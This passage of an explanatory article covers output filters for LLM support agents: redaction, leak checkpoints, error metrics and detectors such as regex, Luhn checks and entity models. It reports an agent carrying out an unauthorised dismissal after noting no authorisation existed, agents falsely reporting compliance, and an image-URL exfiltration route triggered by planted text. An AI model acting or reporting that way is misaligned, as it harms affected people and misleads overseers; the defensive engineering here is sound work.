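# Output filters for LLM agents: redaction, brand rules and system-prompt leakage

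## What output filters do and how their mistakes are counted

An output filter, also called an output guardrail, is a program or model that checks a language model's text before it reaches a user, another program or a log. Companies use output filters to remove personal data and credentials (passwords, API keys and other strings that grant access), to enforce their own rules on wording and tone, and to stop a model from revealing the instructions its operator gave it. Every filter misses some violations and blocks some acceptable text, and much of the work of building one is balancing these two kinds of mistake.

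### A support agent and its filter

A simple chatbot writes one reply to each message, whereas an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a cycle in which the model evaluates a prompt, calls tools (functions in other software, such as a database search), receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same loop in terms of the surrounding program, which calls the model, inspects its output, executes any tool calls and continues until it reaches a stopping point.

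*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, includes a written policy for a retail support agent that can look up orders. *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps most of that policy. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It may then share details of the customer's profile and orders. It must refuse requests about anyone else's account, and it transfers requests its tools can't handle to a human.

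A customer asks where her tablet is and gives her email address. The model writes a tool call to find her account, and the surrounding program runs the search and returns the record. The model then writes a second call to fetch the order before it replies to the customer. A useful reply includes details such as order #W2692684 and tracking number 746342064230, which appear in a retail exchange reproduced in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). The customer needs those exact digits, but a crude program could misclassify them as a bank account number.

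The retailer's own instructions sit in the system prompt, a text that the operator places before the conversation and that the customer normally doesn't see. Here it would hold the service policy, some guidance on style and perhaps an internal limit on refunds. The output filter stands at the other end. It receives the finished reply and determines what the customer gets. (The agent also writes tool arguments and other text that no customer reads, and operators can check that too.)

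### Why operators check from outside the model

The retailer has already told the model not to disclose other people's data, and the model's developer has trained it to follow instructions. A filter seems redundant unless the model still discloses such data fairly often.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 routine office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and counted a trial as passed only if the agent met every criterion. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 52.3% on the same benchmark. In one task from the original study, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was neither of them ordered one by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial that the researchers examined. In one trial it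 searched for the required authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. The task involved no attack on the system. Nearly every failed run also ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, so asking an agent whether it complied is no substitute for checking.

These scores overstate the problem for a support desk, because the benchmark grades long chains of actions, and forgiving a single failed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary replies in *Beyond Single-Policy*. They wrote rulebooks for 30 invented companies and sent requests to chatbots running under them. The five models in the comparison erred on 2.4% to 4.2% of requests governed by one rule and 15.9% to 49.3% of requests governed by several. They designed the multi-rule requests to provoke failures, and less pointed versions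 produced error rates of only 4% to 11%, so the top of the range doesn't predict error rates in live traffic. But they also had people label 1,000 real replies from one company's deployed chatbots, and 17.4% were wrong, with error rates of 9.4% for those where one policy applied and 29.0% for those where several did.

Models seem to be worse at refusing forbidden requests than at handling permitted ones. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against company lists of permitted and forbidden requests. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests that were forbidden.

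Some failures would persist even if models were better at following instructions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the facts that decide whether an action breaks a rule are in permission systems or metadata that the model never sees. Checking whether an address in a reply belongs to the person in the chat, for instance, requires the account database. A filter with access to that database can make the check, but one that sees only the reply lacks the same information as the model.

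OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from a group that catalogues software risks, says that training a model to keep its instructions private can be effective but guarantees nothing, and that an independent system that inspects the output is preferable. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* lists relying on the model to censor itself as an anti-pattern, particularly when a tool has just given the model sensitive data.

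### The possible verdicts

A filter on the retailer's replies can reach six verdicts:

- Allow: the reply goes out as written.
- Mask: the filter replaces the offending characters and sends the rest.
- Rewrite: a program or a second model rewords the offending passage, and the customer sees the new wording.
- Regenerate: the filter sends the reply back to the agent, ideally with a reason, and the agent tries again.
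- Block: the customer gets a stock message, or nothing, in place of the reply.
- Send to a person: the system holds the reply until an employee approves or rejects it.

Products differ in which filtering actions they offer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers block, redact, mask or hash personal data, but by default its detector checks only what users write, not the model's replies. AWS recommends masking for most types of sensitive data, because the rest of the reply stays useful, and blocking for credentials and private keys. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks that validate or redact a final reply, and reserves human approval for tool calls with consequences, such as cancelling an order.

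Regeneration works best when the filter gives a reason for rejecting a draft. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model, a model used only to judge whether text breaks given rules, that was trained to state which rule a reply broke and how, so that the chatbot could correct it. The number of retries needs a limit, or the loop can continue indefinitely when the agent keeps producing drafts that the filter rejects.

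### What counts as the right answer

Whether a verdict was correct is easy to establish for some filters and nearly impossible for others.

The retailer knows its own system prompt and its own API keys word for word. A program can compare a reply with those strings, and either they occur or they don't. Two engineers who look at the same match will agree on it. (A reply that conveys the system prompt's content in fresh words is another matter, since there is no longer a string to compare.)

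Nobody can list all the personal data an output filter might encounter, so the filter has to recognise it by its form and the surrounding text. Card numbers, for example, have a certain length, and addresses tend to follow certain words. It isn't always clear what counts as personal data, and its presence in an output isn't always a violation. If a customer asks for her own delivery address, the agent can give it to her, but giving her somebody else's address would be a breach, even if the format and the rest of the sentence were the same.

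Checking a tone rule such as "be warm but never pushy" takes judgement, because there is no reference string or characteristic format to look for, and competent people will disagree about borderline replies. They can agree well when the rules are specific. Three annotators rechecked 743 conversations from the rule-following dataset that Hoover and colleagues built, and their result matched the dataset's labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the researchers had already removed ambiguous rules, and a company's brand rules may still contain them. When judges don't agree this well, the measured error rate depends heavily on which judge is used. Liu and colleagues asked five models to judge the same chatbots' replies to 300 requests, and the share marked wrong ranged from 33% to 70% depending on the judge.

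### Four measures

Given a set of replies with trusted labels, every verdict falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the filter flagged, and a false negative (FN) is one that it missed. A false positive (FP) is a legitimate reply that it flagged, and a true negative (TN) is one that it left alone. Four ratios follow:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

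$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real violations. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate replies that the filter flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless when violations are rare. If one reply in a thousand breaks a rule, a filter that allows everything is 99.9% accurate.

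Liu and colleagues published the full counts for model judges on 200 replies. People had labelled 115 of the replies wrong and 85 right. The rates below are calculated from these counts.

| Judge | Wrong replies caught (of 115) | Right replies flagged (of 85) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 10 | 86.1% | 90.8% | 11.8% | 88.4% |
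| GPT-5.5 | 115 | 38 | 100% | 75.2% | 44.7% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 19 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 22.4% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 2 | 72.2% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, checklist for each request | 80 | 4 | 69.6% | 95.2% | 4.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole rulebook | 30 | 2 | 26.1% | 93.8% | 2.4% | 40.8% |

GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also flags nearly half of all the good replies, which is too many for a live filter that blocks replies. F1 doesn't reflect this because its formula leaves out true negatives. In the bottom row, Gemini 3 Flash was given the whole rulebook, and 94% of its flags were correct, but it missed three quarters of the errors. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, warns that a filter can achieve high precision by flagging only a small subset of the unsafe material.

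The two Gemini 3 Flash rows also show that an outside check is useful largely because it has a narrower job than the agent. The same model caught 26% of errors when it had to work out which rules applied, and 70% when it had a short list of what that particular reply should include and avoid. A check that has to redo all of the agent's reasoning faces the same difficulty as the agent.

### Rare violations and the base rate

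More than half the replies in that test were wrong. The share will be lower in a retailer's live traffic, and that difference will affect precision more than most improvements to the filter could.

Take 100,000 replies of which 100 contain a real violation, and a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures sound good. The filter catches 95 of the 100 violations. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate replies, which is 999 of them. The precision is

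$$\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 8.7\%$$

so roughly ten of every eleven alarms are false. On a test set split evenly between violations and clean replies, the identical filter would show a precision of 99%.

Better recall barely improves precision. A filter that caught all 100 violations would still have a precision of 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead leaves about 100 false alarms and raises precision to 49%. When violations are rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, and the combined rate rises when several filters check the same reply.

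Precision is higher where violations are common. If 17.4% of replies were wrong, as in the real traffic that Liu and colleagues labelled, the same filter would have a precision of 95%. An operator therefore needs an estimate of how often replies break each rule to interpret a vendor's precision figure. Small tests also leave the false positive rate uncertain. If a filter raises no alarm on 3,000 clean replies, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%, and many published tests use far fewer replies.

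One of the small studies still shows where false alarms can come from. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, ran a pattern-matching filter over 29 labelled drafts from an email-answering system. They report a recall of 0.688, a precision of 0.733 and a false-block rate of 0.308, which works out to 11 of 16 violations caught and 4 of 13 clean drafts blocked. All the false blocks happened because harmless text had the same format as sensitive data. The filter mistook a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number for payment cards, and a ticket number for a national insurance number. It missed violations whose wording or formatting differed slightly from its patterns. Grynets and colleagues wrote many of the drafts to defeat the filter, so the rates are weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary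 mail. The retailer should still expect false blocks like these, because its replies contain many long numbers.

### What a false alarm costs

Grynets and colleagues argue for reporting false blocks and misses separately, because a false block wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local languages, measures usefulness by the false positive rate, because false alarms in live deployment had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

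The harm from a mistake also depends on the filter's purpose. If a personal-data filter wrongly removes a tracking number, the customer gets a message with a blank in its place. She has to ask again, and the agent will probably produce the same number, which the filter will remove again. AWS warns that overly broad masking rules degrade output until users find ways around the filter, and then it no longer protects anyone.

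When a filter that guards the system prompt raises a false alarm, the user can lose the whole answer. For example, a retailer's system prompt might state the return period, and a customer might ask how long she has to send back a pair of shoes. The correct reply repeats a sentence of the prompt. If the filter blocks it, she gets an apology instead of information that the retailer publishes on its website.

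When a tone filter wrongly changes a reply, the result is stilted. For example, a rule against promising customers anything might make "the manufacturer gives a two-year guarantee" vaguer and less accurate. Each mistake is minor, but a style filter that rewrites readily can affect thousands of replies a day, and customers rarely complain about the wording in a way that would alert anyone.

The number of acceptable false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The filter in the base-rate example raises about 10.5 false alarms for each violation it catches, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than 10.5 times the harm of a false alarm. A leaked credential is easily that much worse than a blanked-out order number, but an extra exclamation mark does too little harm to justify that many false alarms of any kind.

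## Where in an agent's run text is checked

So far the retailer's filter has checked only the final reply. Before replying, the agent writes other texts that the customer may never see, and some of them go to other companies.

### One request, step by step

Take the customer who asks where her tablet is. Suppose the retailer has connected its agent to a delivery company's tracking service, to a second agent that decides on compensation, and to a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. The run might go as follows:

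1. The model reasons about the request, and the chat window shows her a version of that reasoning.
2. The model writes tool calls containing her email address and order number, and the retailer's own systems return the records.
3. It writes a call containing the tracking number, which goes to the delivery company.
4. The parcel is late, so the model writes a message to the compensation agent.
5. It saves a note about the delay to memory.
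6. It writes the reply, with the order number, a new delivery date, a link to the tracking page and a picture of the tablet.

Meanwhile the surrounding program copies these texts into logs and traces. (A trace is a step-by-step record of one run, which engineers use to find faults.)

| Text | Who can read it | What a filter there sees | What a false alarm breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed reasoning | The customer | Prose, sometimes with raw records in it | The explanation has gaps |
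| Tool arguments | Whoever runs the tool | Short values in named fields | The call fails or acts on wrong data |
| Messages to other agents | The other agent, and whoever runs it | Prose that retells the task | The other agent lacks a fact it needs |
| Memory entries | Later runs, and anyone with access to the store | Short notes or fields | The fact is missing from every later run |
| Links and images in the reply | The customer, and the server at each address | Web addresses | She loses the tracking page or the picture |
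| Logs and traces | Engineers, and often an outside monitoring company | Copies of everything above | Engineers can't reconstruct a fault |

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching policies to agents, defines eight points at which a program can pause a run and check it: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. Memory writes and messages to other agents have no point of their own, so a policy has to check them after the model call, or at the tool call if the agent sends them through a tool.

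### How much leaks before the reply

Most privacy benchmarks test a single surface, so they can't show how these points compare, according to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026). *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared several, using 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task had a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. Revealing any field the task didn't require counted as a leak. The researchers used planted markers, pattern matching and a model judge to detect leaks. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94.

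In the two-agent runs, leaks occurred in the final reply 27.2% of the time, in shared memory 46.7% and in messages between the agents 68.8%. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their replies, so dividing the work made the replies cleaner but raised the share of runs with a leak somewhere to 68.9%. In 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs (41.7%), the reply was clean but an internal channel leaked. These made up about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

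The rates depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Internal messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large, and newer models have replaced both. In a smaller set of tasks used to test defences, the order was reversed, and replies leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). The definition of a leak is also strict, since it includes oversharing between two agents of the same company, which El Yagoubi and colleagues say they don't always count as a breach. Attacks don't explain the high rate, because internal messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest one.

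They also sampled tool arguments and logs from 100 tasks per model. Between 62% and 86% of runs sent unneeded sensitive data to tools, and the logs leaked even more often.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of these tasks on eight agent frameworks, the software kits that pass text between agents and tools. All eight used the same model, but the leak rate ranged from 0.3% on Google's framework to 43.4% on AutoGen. Tool inputs and outputs leaked most, and final replies leaked much less. A low leak rate can result from an agent doing less of its task, and so having less to disclose. In *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, the Llama models leaked least and also completed the smallest share of their tasks.

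Ogundoyin and Ikram then added agents to the original pair and varied how they were connected. The share of runs with a leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but in up to 52.2% of runs the protected value now reached one of the added agents, which had no right to it. Leakage also varied by type of data. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which leaked least of the four models they compared, passed identifiers such as account numbers to the added agents in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. A filter that checks only for number formats would miss most of what this model leaks.

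### Products often leave the internal points unchecked

AWS lists filtering only the replies that users see as an anti-pattern. It recommends sending every output through the same filter, including messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs, because attackers may extract data through channels other than the reply. AgentLeak's defence test supports this: a filter on the final reply cut leaks in that reply from 48% to 1%, but internal channels still leaked at 31%.

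AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that the filter in its Bedrock service doesn't check the arguments a model writes into tool calls or the results that tools return. For instance, an email address that the model passes to a file-writing tool goes through unmasked. To filter these arguments, an operator has to extract them and submit them to a filter separately.

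Microsoft's Foundry platform offers checks on tool calls and tool responses, in preview, but scans them only if the operator has set a control for those points. An agent's own settings also completely replace those of the underlying model, so a team that gives its agent custom controls can lose protection it thought the agent had inherited. OpenAI also separates output guardrails, which check the final reply, from tool guardrails, which check arguments and results. The retailer could switch on the output guardrail, see it working in the chat window, and still send whole customer records to the delivery company.

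### Tool arguments

Models tend to include unnecessary personal data in tool calls. For example, an agent may send a delivery company the customer's name and the reason for her complaint along with the tracking number it needs. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests and found unnecessary personal data in 81% to 88% of the tool calls. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. In one of their examples, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital when it needed only the city.

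A false alarm does more damage in a tool argument than in a reply, where it only leaves a blank. If a filter masks an order number in a tool argument, the order system searches for the placeholder and finds nothing. The agent may retry, have the number masked again, and tell the customer that her order doesn't exist. The risk also grows with each call. A filter that wrongly alters 1% of legitimate calls will spoil about 5% of runs that make five calls.

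Detection is also harder in tool arguments. Before tuning, Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 85.3% of identifiers and similar formatted values in messages between agents, but only 39.2% of those in tool arguments. A bare number in a field lacks the surrounding words that would help classify it.

An agent's tools usually come with a schema, which describes each field and whether a call requires it. Li and Xu built a filter that uses the schema to delete personal data from optional fields and make required values less precise, for example by replacing a street address with a city. On 307 live tool calls, the filter cut their score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, counting only the data that it detected. Every call remained valid, but a valid call doesn't always return a useful result. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results, and the other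 four were all map requests that had lost a necessary address. On 20 harmless scenarios, the filter raised a false alarm in four and altered the text in two.

Blocking whole calls was far worse. A strict policy that blocked any call with highly sensitive data left usable arguments in only 3% of scenarios, although nearly all the scenarios were designed to contain such data.

This suggests that the retailer should treat fields differently. An order-number field can accept only text in the retailer's order-number format, so it doesn't need a general detector. Free-text fields such as "reason" or "notes", where Li and Xu found most of the oversharing, do need one. Some checks can ignore the content and use only the destination. In Microsoft's example, a policy checks the recipient of an email just before the agent sends it and denies any address outside the company. The retailer could similarly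 require that order details go only to the email address on the account.

### Messages to other agents

The compensation agent needs the length of the parcel's delay and the price of the tablet. The simplest way to provide them is to forward the whole conversation, but that also passes on the customer's email address and anything else she has mentioned.

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter that masked every field the receiving channel wasn't allowed to have. Over 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the agents' success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because one agent no longer had something it legitimately needed. In a separate test of 50 tasks, the success rate dropped to between 35% and 65% when settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data.

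A filter can avoid some of that damage by checking who will receive the text. For instance, it can let the compensation agent see the price of the tablet but hide it from an agent that books couriers. Ogundoyin and Ikram built such a filter and compared it with one that redacts everything it detects. Both let through a similar share of unauthorised disclosures (29.3% and 28.3%), but the recipient-aware filter preserved 94.1% of the authorised ones, while blanket redaction preserved only 20.5%. The figures for authorised disclosures are weak evidence, because they rest on 303 disclosures from ten scenarios and the same table lists 0% for runs with no filter, where every authorised disclosure should have survived.

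They found that the detector had never flagged the value in 95.5% of the remaining leaks, so better rules about recipients would have made little difference. Agents disclosed protected values in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. An operator who can't run a slow, thorough check on every message could reserve it for turns that ask for confirmation.

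### Memory and displayed reasoning

Text that leaks into an agent's memory can come back much later. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on credentials in groups of agents, describes how a key the task doesn't require can enter the shared context and reappear in summaries, generated code, logs or the final reply. If the retailer's agent keeps one memory for all customers, a different customer may eventually read the leaked text.

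The filter has to run before the agent saves text to memory. AWS's memory service removes personal data from its long-term records by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original text, so a company that isn't allowed to store such data in any form has to filter the text first. False alarms also persist. If the filter masks an order number in a note and the original conversation is gone, the agent will find a placeholder every time it reads the note.

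Writing less to memory reduces both problems. *MNC* (2026), a paper on private communication between agents, points out that a memory component may need only a receipt that a task is complete, without the private facts behind it. The retailer's agent could store "late delivery, compensation paid" with the order number and look up the rest in the order system when needed.

Reasoning can contain data that the model later leaves out of its reply. Sensitive data appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logs, which included its reasoning, in 85% of AgentLeak's sampled tasks, and in its tool arguments in 74%. A filter can't always edit the reasoning. According to *PII and secrets redaction*, Grafana's documentation for a monitoring product, the product's filters on requests to the model skip reasoning blocks because the model's provider signs them and any change would invalidate the signature. The retailer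 can still filter the copy it displays and leave the signed original unchanged, or it can display no reasoning. A false alarm in the displayed copy does little harm, since the customer still gets her answer in the reply.

### Links and remote images

A reply can send data to someone other than the customer. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the browser requests it by sending its URL to the server that hosts it. If the model has added the customer's email address to the end of that URL, whoever runs the server receives it. The customer doesn't have to click anything, and the image may be too small to notice. An ordinary link sends the data only when clicked, although some chat programs fetch linked pages automatically to show a preview.

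A model can produce such an address after reading text that an attacker has planted, for example in a product review that a tool returns. It can also do so by accident, when it copies a link that already contains personal details. A personal-data detector is a poor defence, because an address can encode these details so that they no longer look like a name or an email address.

An allowlist avoids this difficulty by checking where an address leads instead of what it contains. The program finds every address in the reply, extracts the host (the part that identifies the server) and compares it with a list. The retailer's list might include its own website, its image server and the delivery company. If a host isn't on the list, the program removes images from it and turns links to it into plain text. The program has to compare the host exactly, since an attacker can put the retailer's name elsewhere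 in an address. It also has to recognise every form of link that the chat window will display, so it is safer to apply the list in the chat window itself. Web browsers can also enforce a list of permitted image hosts. Routing all images through the retailer's own server doesn't help if that server will fetch any address, because its request sends the attacker the same data.

Data can still escape through a site on the allowlist if that site forwards visitors to any address they supply, or lets outsiders host files and see who requests them. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the model supply only a tracking number, not a web address. The program checks the number and inserts it into a fixed link to the delivery company.

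False alarms from an allowlist are at least predictable. A customer who asks for the tablet's manual won't get a working link until somebody adds the manufacturer's site to the list, and then the link will work every time. AWS's filter is blunter. It can mask web addresses, but a retailer that turned this on would risk losing its own tracking links too.

### Logs and traces

Logs collect the text from every other point, and filtering a reply doesn't clean the copy in the log. With Bedrock, the invocation logs always contain the original request, whatever the filter did to it. The filter's own report also contains the personal data it matched, unmasked, so that the application can use it. A developer who saves these reports to monitor the filter therefore also saves the data it was meant to remove. AWS recommends recording the type of data, the action taken and the destination, none of which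 requires the value itself, and setting an alarm for a sudden rise in detections.

Grafana's software redacts secrets from traces before the application sends them to the monitoring service. It checks the assistant's text and reasoning only against high-confidence patterns, such as the distinctive prefixes of AWS or GitHub access keys. It checks tool arguments, tool results and system prompts against broader patterns as well, which match assignments such as "PASSWORD=" or "API_KEY=". These would raise many false alarms in the assistant's prose, because a model explaining a configuration file will often write "API_KEY=" with no real key after it. The same characters are more likely to precede a working credential in a tool argument.

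This division suits traces because the filter changes only a copy. A false alarm in a recorded tool argument makes debugging harder but doesn't affect the call. On live traffic, the same settings would apply the most error-prone patterns to tool arguments, where a false alarm stops the agent from working. An operator who copies Grafana's design for live filtering should therefore use the broad patterns on tool arguments only to raise alerts, or limit them to free-text fields.

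Operators have to switch the trace filter on, and it looks for credentials and email addresses but not names, phone numbers or postal addresses, so the tablet customer's home address would stay in the trace. The documentation lists the assistant's text among the things the filter scans, but elsewhere lists newly generated responses as not covered. The retailer can find out which is correct by having the agent output a dummy key and then searching the traces for it.

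## Detecting personal data and credentials

At each of these checkpoints the retailer needs a detector, a program that marks spans (continuous stretches of characters) that look like personal data or credentials. Some detectors match patterns or measure how random a string looks. Others are models trained to recognise names and identifiers from the surrounding text. Production systems often combine these methods, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of personal data in model reasoning. A detector only finds candidates, and whether this customer may see them is a separate decision.

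### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression, or regex, is a template that a program compares with text. The template for a US social security number, for instance, is three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. A regex runs in a fraction of a millisecond, and an engineer can always work out why it matched.

A template can also require certain text nearby. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that matches a US postcode only after a two-letter state code and removes only the digits, so the "TN" in "TN 38103" stays readable. The paper's template for dates of birth requires "DOB" or "Date of birth" before the date, so it doesn't redact other dates.

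Payment cards allow a stricter test, because the last digit of a card number depends on all the others. The Luhn check works as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If the result is greater than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, including those you didn't double.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies reserve for testing, passes the Luhn check. Doubling every second digit turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10.

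*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) quotes the number 6518 1544 4620 9804 from AI4Privacy, a collection of invented texts with labelled personal data.

| Digit | 6 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After steps 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

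The total is 76, so the number fails, although AI4Privacy labels it as a card number.

Only one final digit passes the check for any given first fifteen, so the check rejects nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. It would probably not flag an order reference like the one that Grynets and colleagues' filter mistook for a card, but a tenth of a retailer's references would still pass as card numbers. TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes traffic to language models, recommends also checking the length and opening digits, which differ between card networks (e.g. American Express numbers have 15 digits).

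However, a filter that requires a valid checksum can miss real card data. Changing any single digit makes a valid number fail, so if the agent copies a card number with one mistake, the filter will let the other fifteen digits through. It will also miss "my card ends in 4327". Hsu and Berlin therefore leave the checksum out of their detector and rely on context. Under their rules, "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" contains a card number even though the digits fail the checksum, while "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" doesn't, although its digits pass.

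### Randomness tests for keys

Searching for known prefixes or for the operator's own keys won't find a customer's password, or a key with no prefix that a tool has just returned. Some programs look for these by measuring how random a string is. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string that consists of character $i$. In the eight-letter string "password", s appears twice and six other letters appear once each, so $H = 6\times\tfrac18\times 3+\tfrac28\times 2 = 2.75$ bits per character. Strings that use many different characters about equally often score higher.

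| String | What it is | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 746342064230 | The tablet's tracking number | 2.52 |
| password | A bad password | 2.75 |
| Summer2026! | A slightly better password | 3.10 |
| d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e | The MD5 hash of an empty file | 3.39 |
| documentary | An ordinary word | 3.46 |

No threshold separates the passwords from the harmless strings in this table. Short strings are the main problem, since any word without repeated letters gets the highest score possible for its length. Skipping strings shorter than, say, 20 characters excludes nearly all words, but also most passwords that people choose themselves.

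A detector that looks for long, random strings can mistake hashes for credentials. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a message, and it looks random by design. Hexadecimal notation has only 16 characters, so a hash written in it can't exceed 4 bits of entropy per character, while a random 40-character key made of letters and digits usually scores between 4.5 and 5. A threshold of 4.5 would leave those hashes alone, but it would also miss every key written in hexadecimal. Trained models have the same difficulty. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists hashes, placeholders and sample credentials among the strings that the detector may wrongly remove.

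### Named-entity models

Names follow no fixed pattern, and a list of first names would include Rose, Mark and Jordan, which are also ordinary words or places. A named-entity model uses context instead. Trained on text with labels for people, organisations and places, it learns to predict each word's label from the words around it, so it can treat "Jordan" as a person in "Jordan emailed" and as a country in "a flight to Jordan".

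The free software library spaCy includes entity models. Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines a spaCy model with patterns, checksums and lists of supporting words. Entity models make mistakes that a regex wouldn't. In Yashwant and colleagues' tests, spaCy mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and it sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below.

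Most entity models recognise a fixed set of categories. The GLiNER family accepts category names along with the text, so an operator can add "loyalty card number" without retraining the model. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a version trained on 42 types of personal data, including credentials. This version had the highest F1 of five systems on SPY, a set of invented legal and medical questions. But popular GLiNER models process the category descriptions again with every text, so each check takes more computation as the descriptions become more detailed.

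### Regex, Presidio and hybrids compared

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs for detecting personal data in November 2026. The designs checked text going into a model, but detection works the same way on text coming out. The 100 invented CVs in the test averaged 523 characters and together contained 900 items of personal data to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as employers and skills. All four designs received the applicant's name and searched for it directly. The hybrid used Presidio only for other people's names and regexes for the rest. The fast hybrid called spaCy's entity component directly instead of using Presidio.

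| Design | Personal data caught | Business terms kept | Median time per CV | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

Regex missed the names of all 100 referees but caught everything else. Yashwant and colleagues recommend the fast hybrid, with regex as a fallback if the model fails to load. The language model took a median of 9.1 seconds per request, and even Presidio added only 0.4% to the request time.

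The timings are more convincing than the perfect scores. The referees' names came from a list of five, so the models' entire advantage over regex is that they recognised five names. The business terms were left unmasked partly because the researchers had added a stop-list of words that cancel a detected name. Without it, the model-based designs would have masked "pallet jack". But a stop-list can also cause misses, because if it contains "jack", the name of a referee called Jack Miller stays in the text. Yashwant and colleagues say that the 100% applies only to this set of CVs and that they expect some misses on messier text.

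Presidio does much worse on text that nobody has tuned it for. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it with default settings on several public datasets and measured an F1 of 0.430 on English customer-support messages and 0.273 on medical questions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Uppala counted a span as correct only if it matched the exact start and end characters, whereas Yashwant and colleagues only checked whether the sensitive value was still in the text.

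### Language models that mark spans

A general-purpose language model can detect personal data by following written instructions. It can return the whole text with placeholders in place of the data, or it can list the sensitive strings for a program to find and remove.

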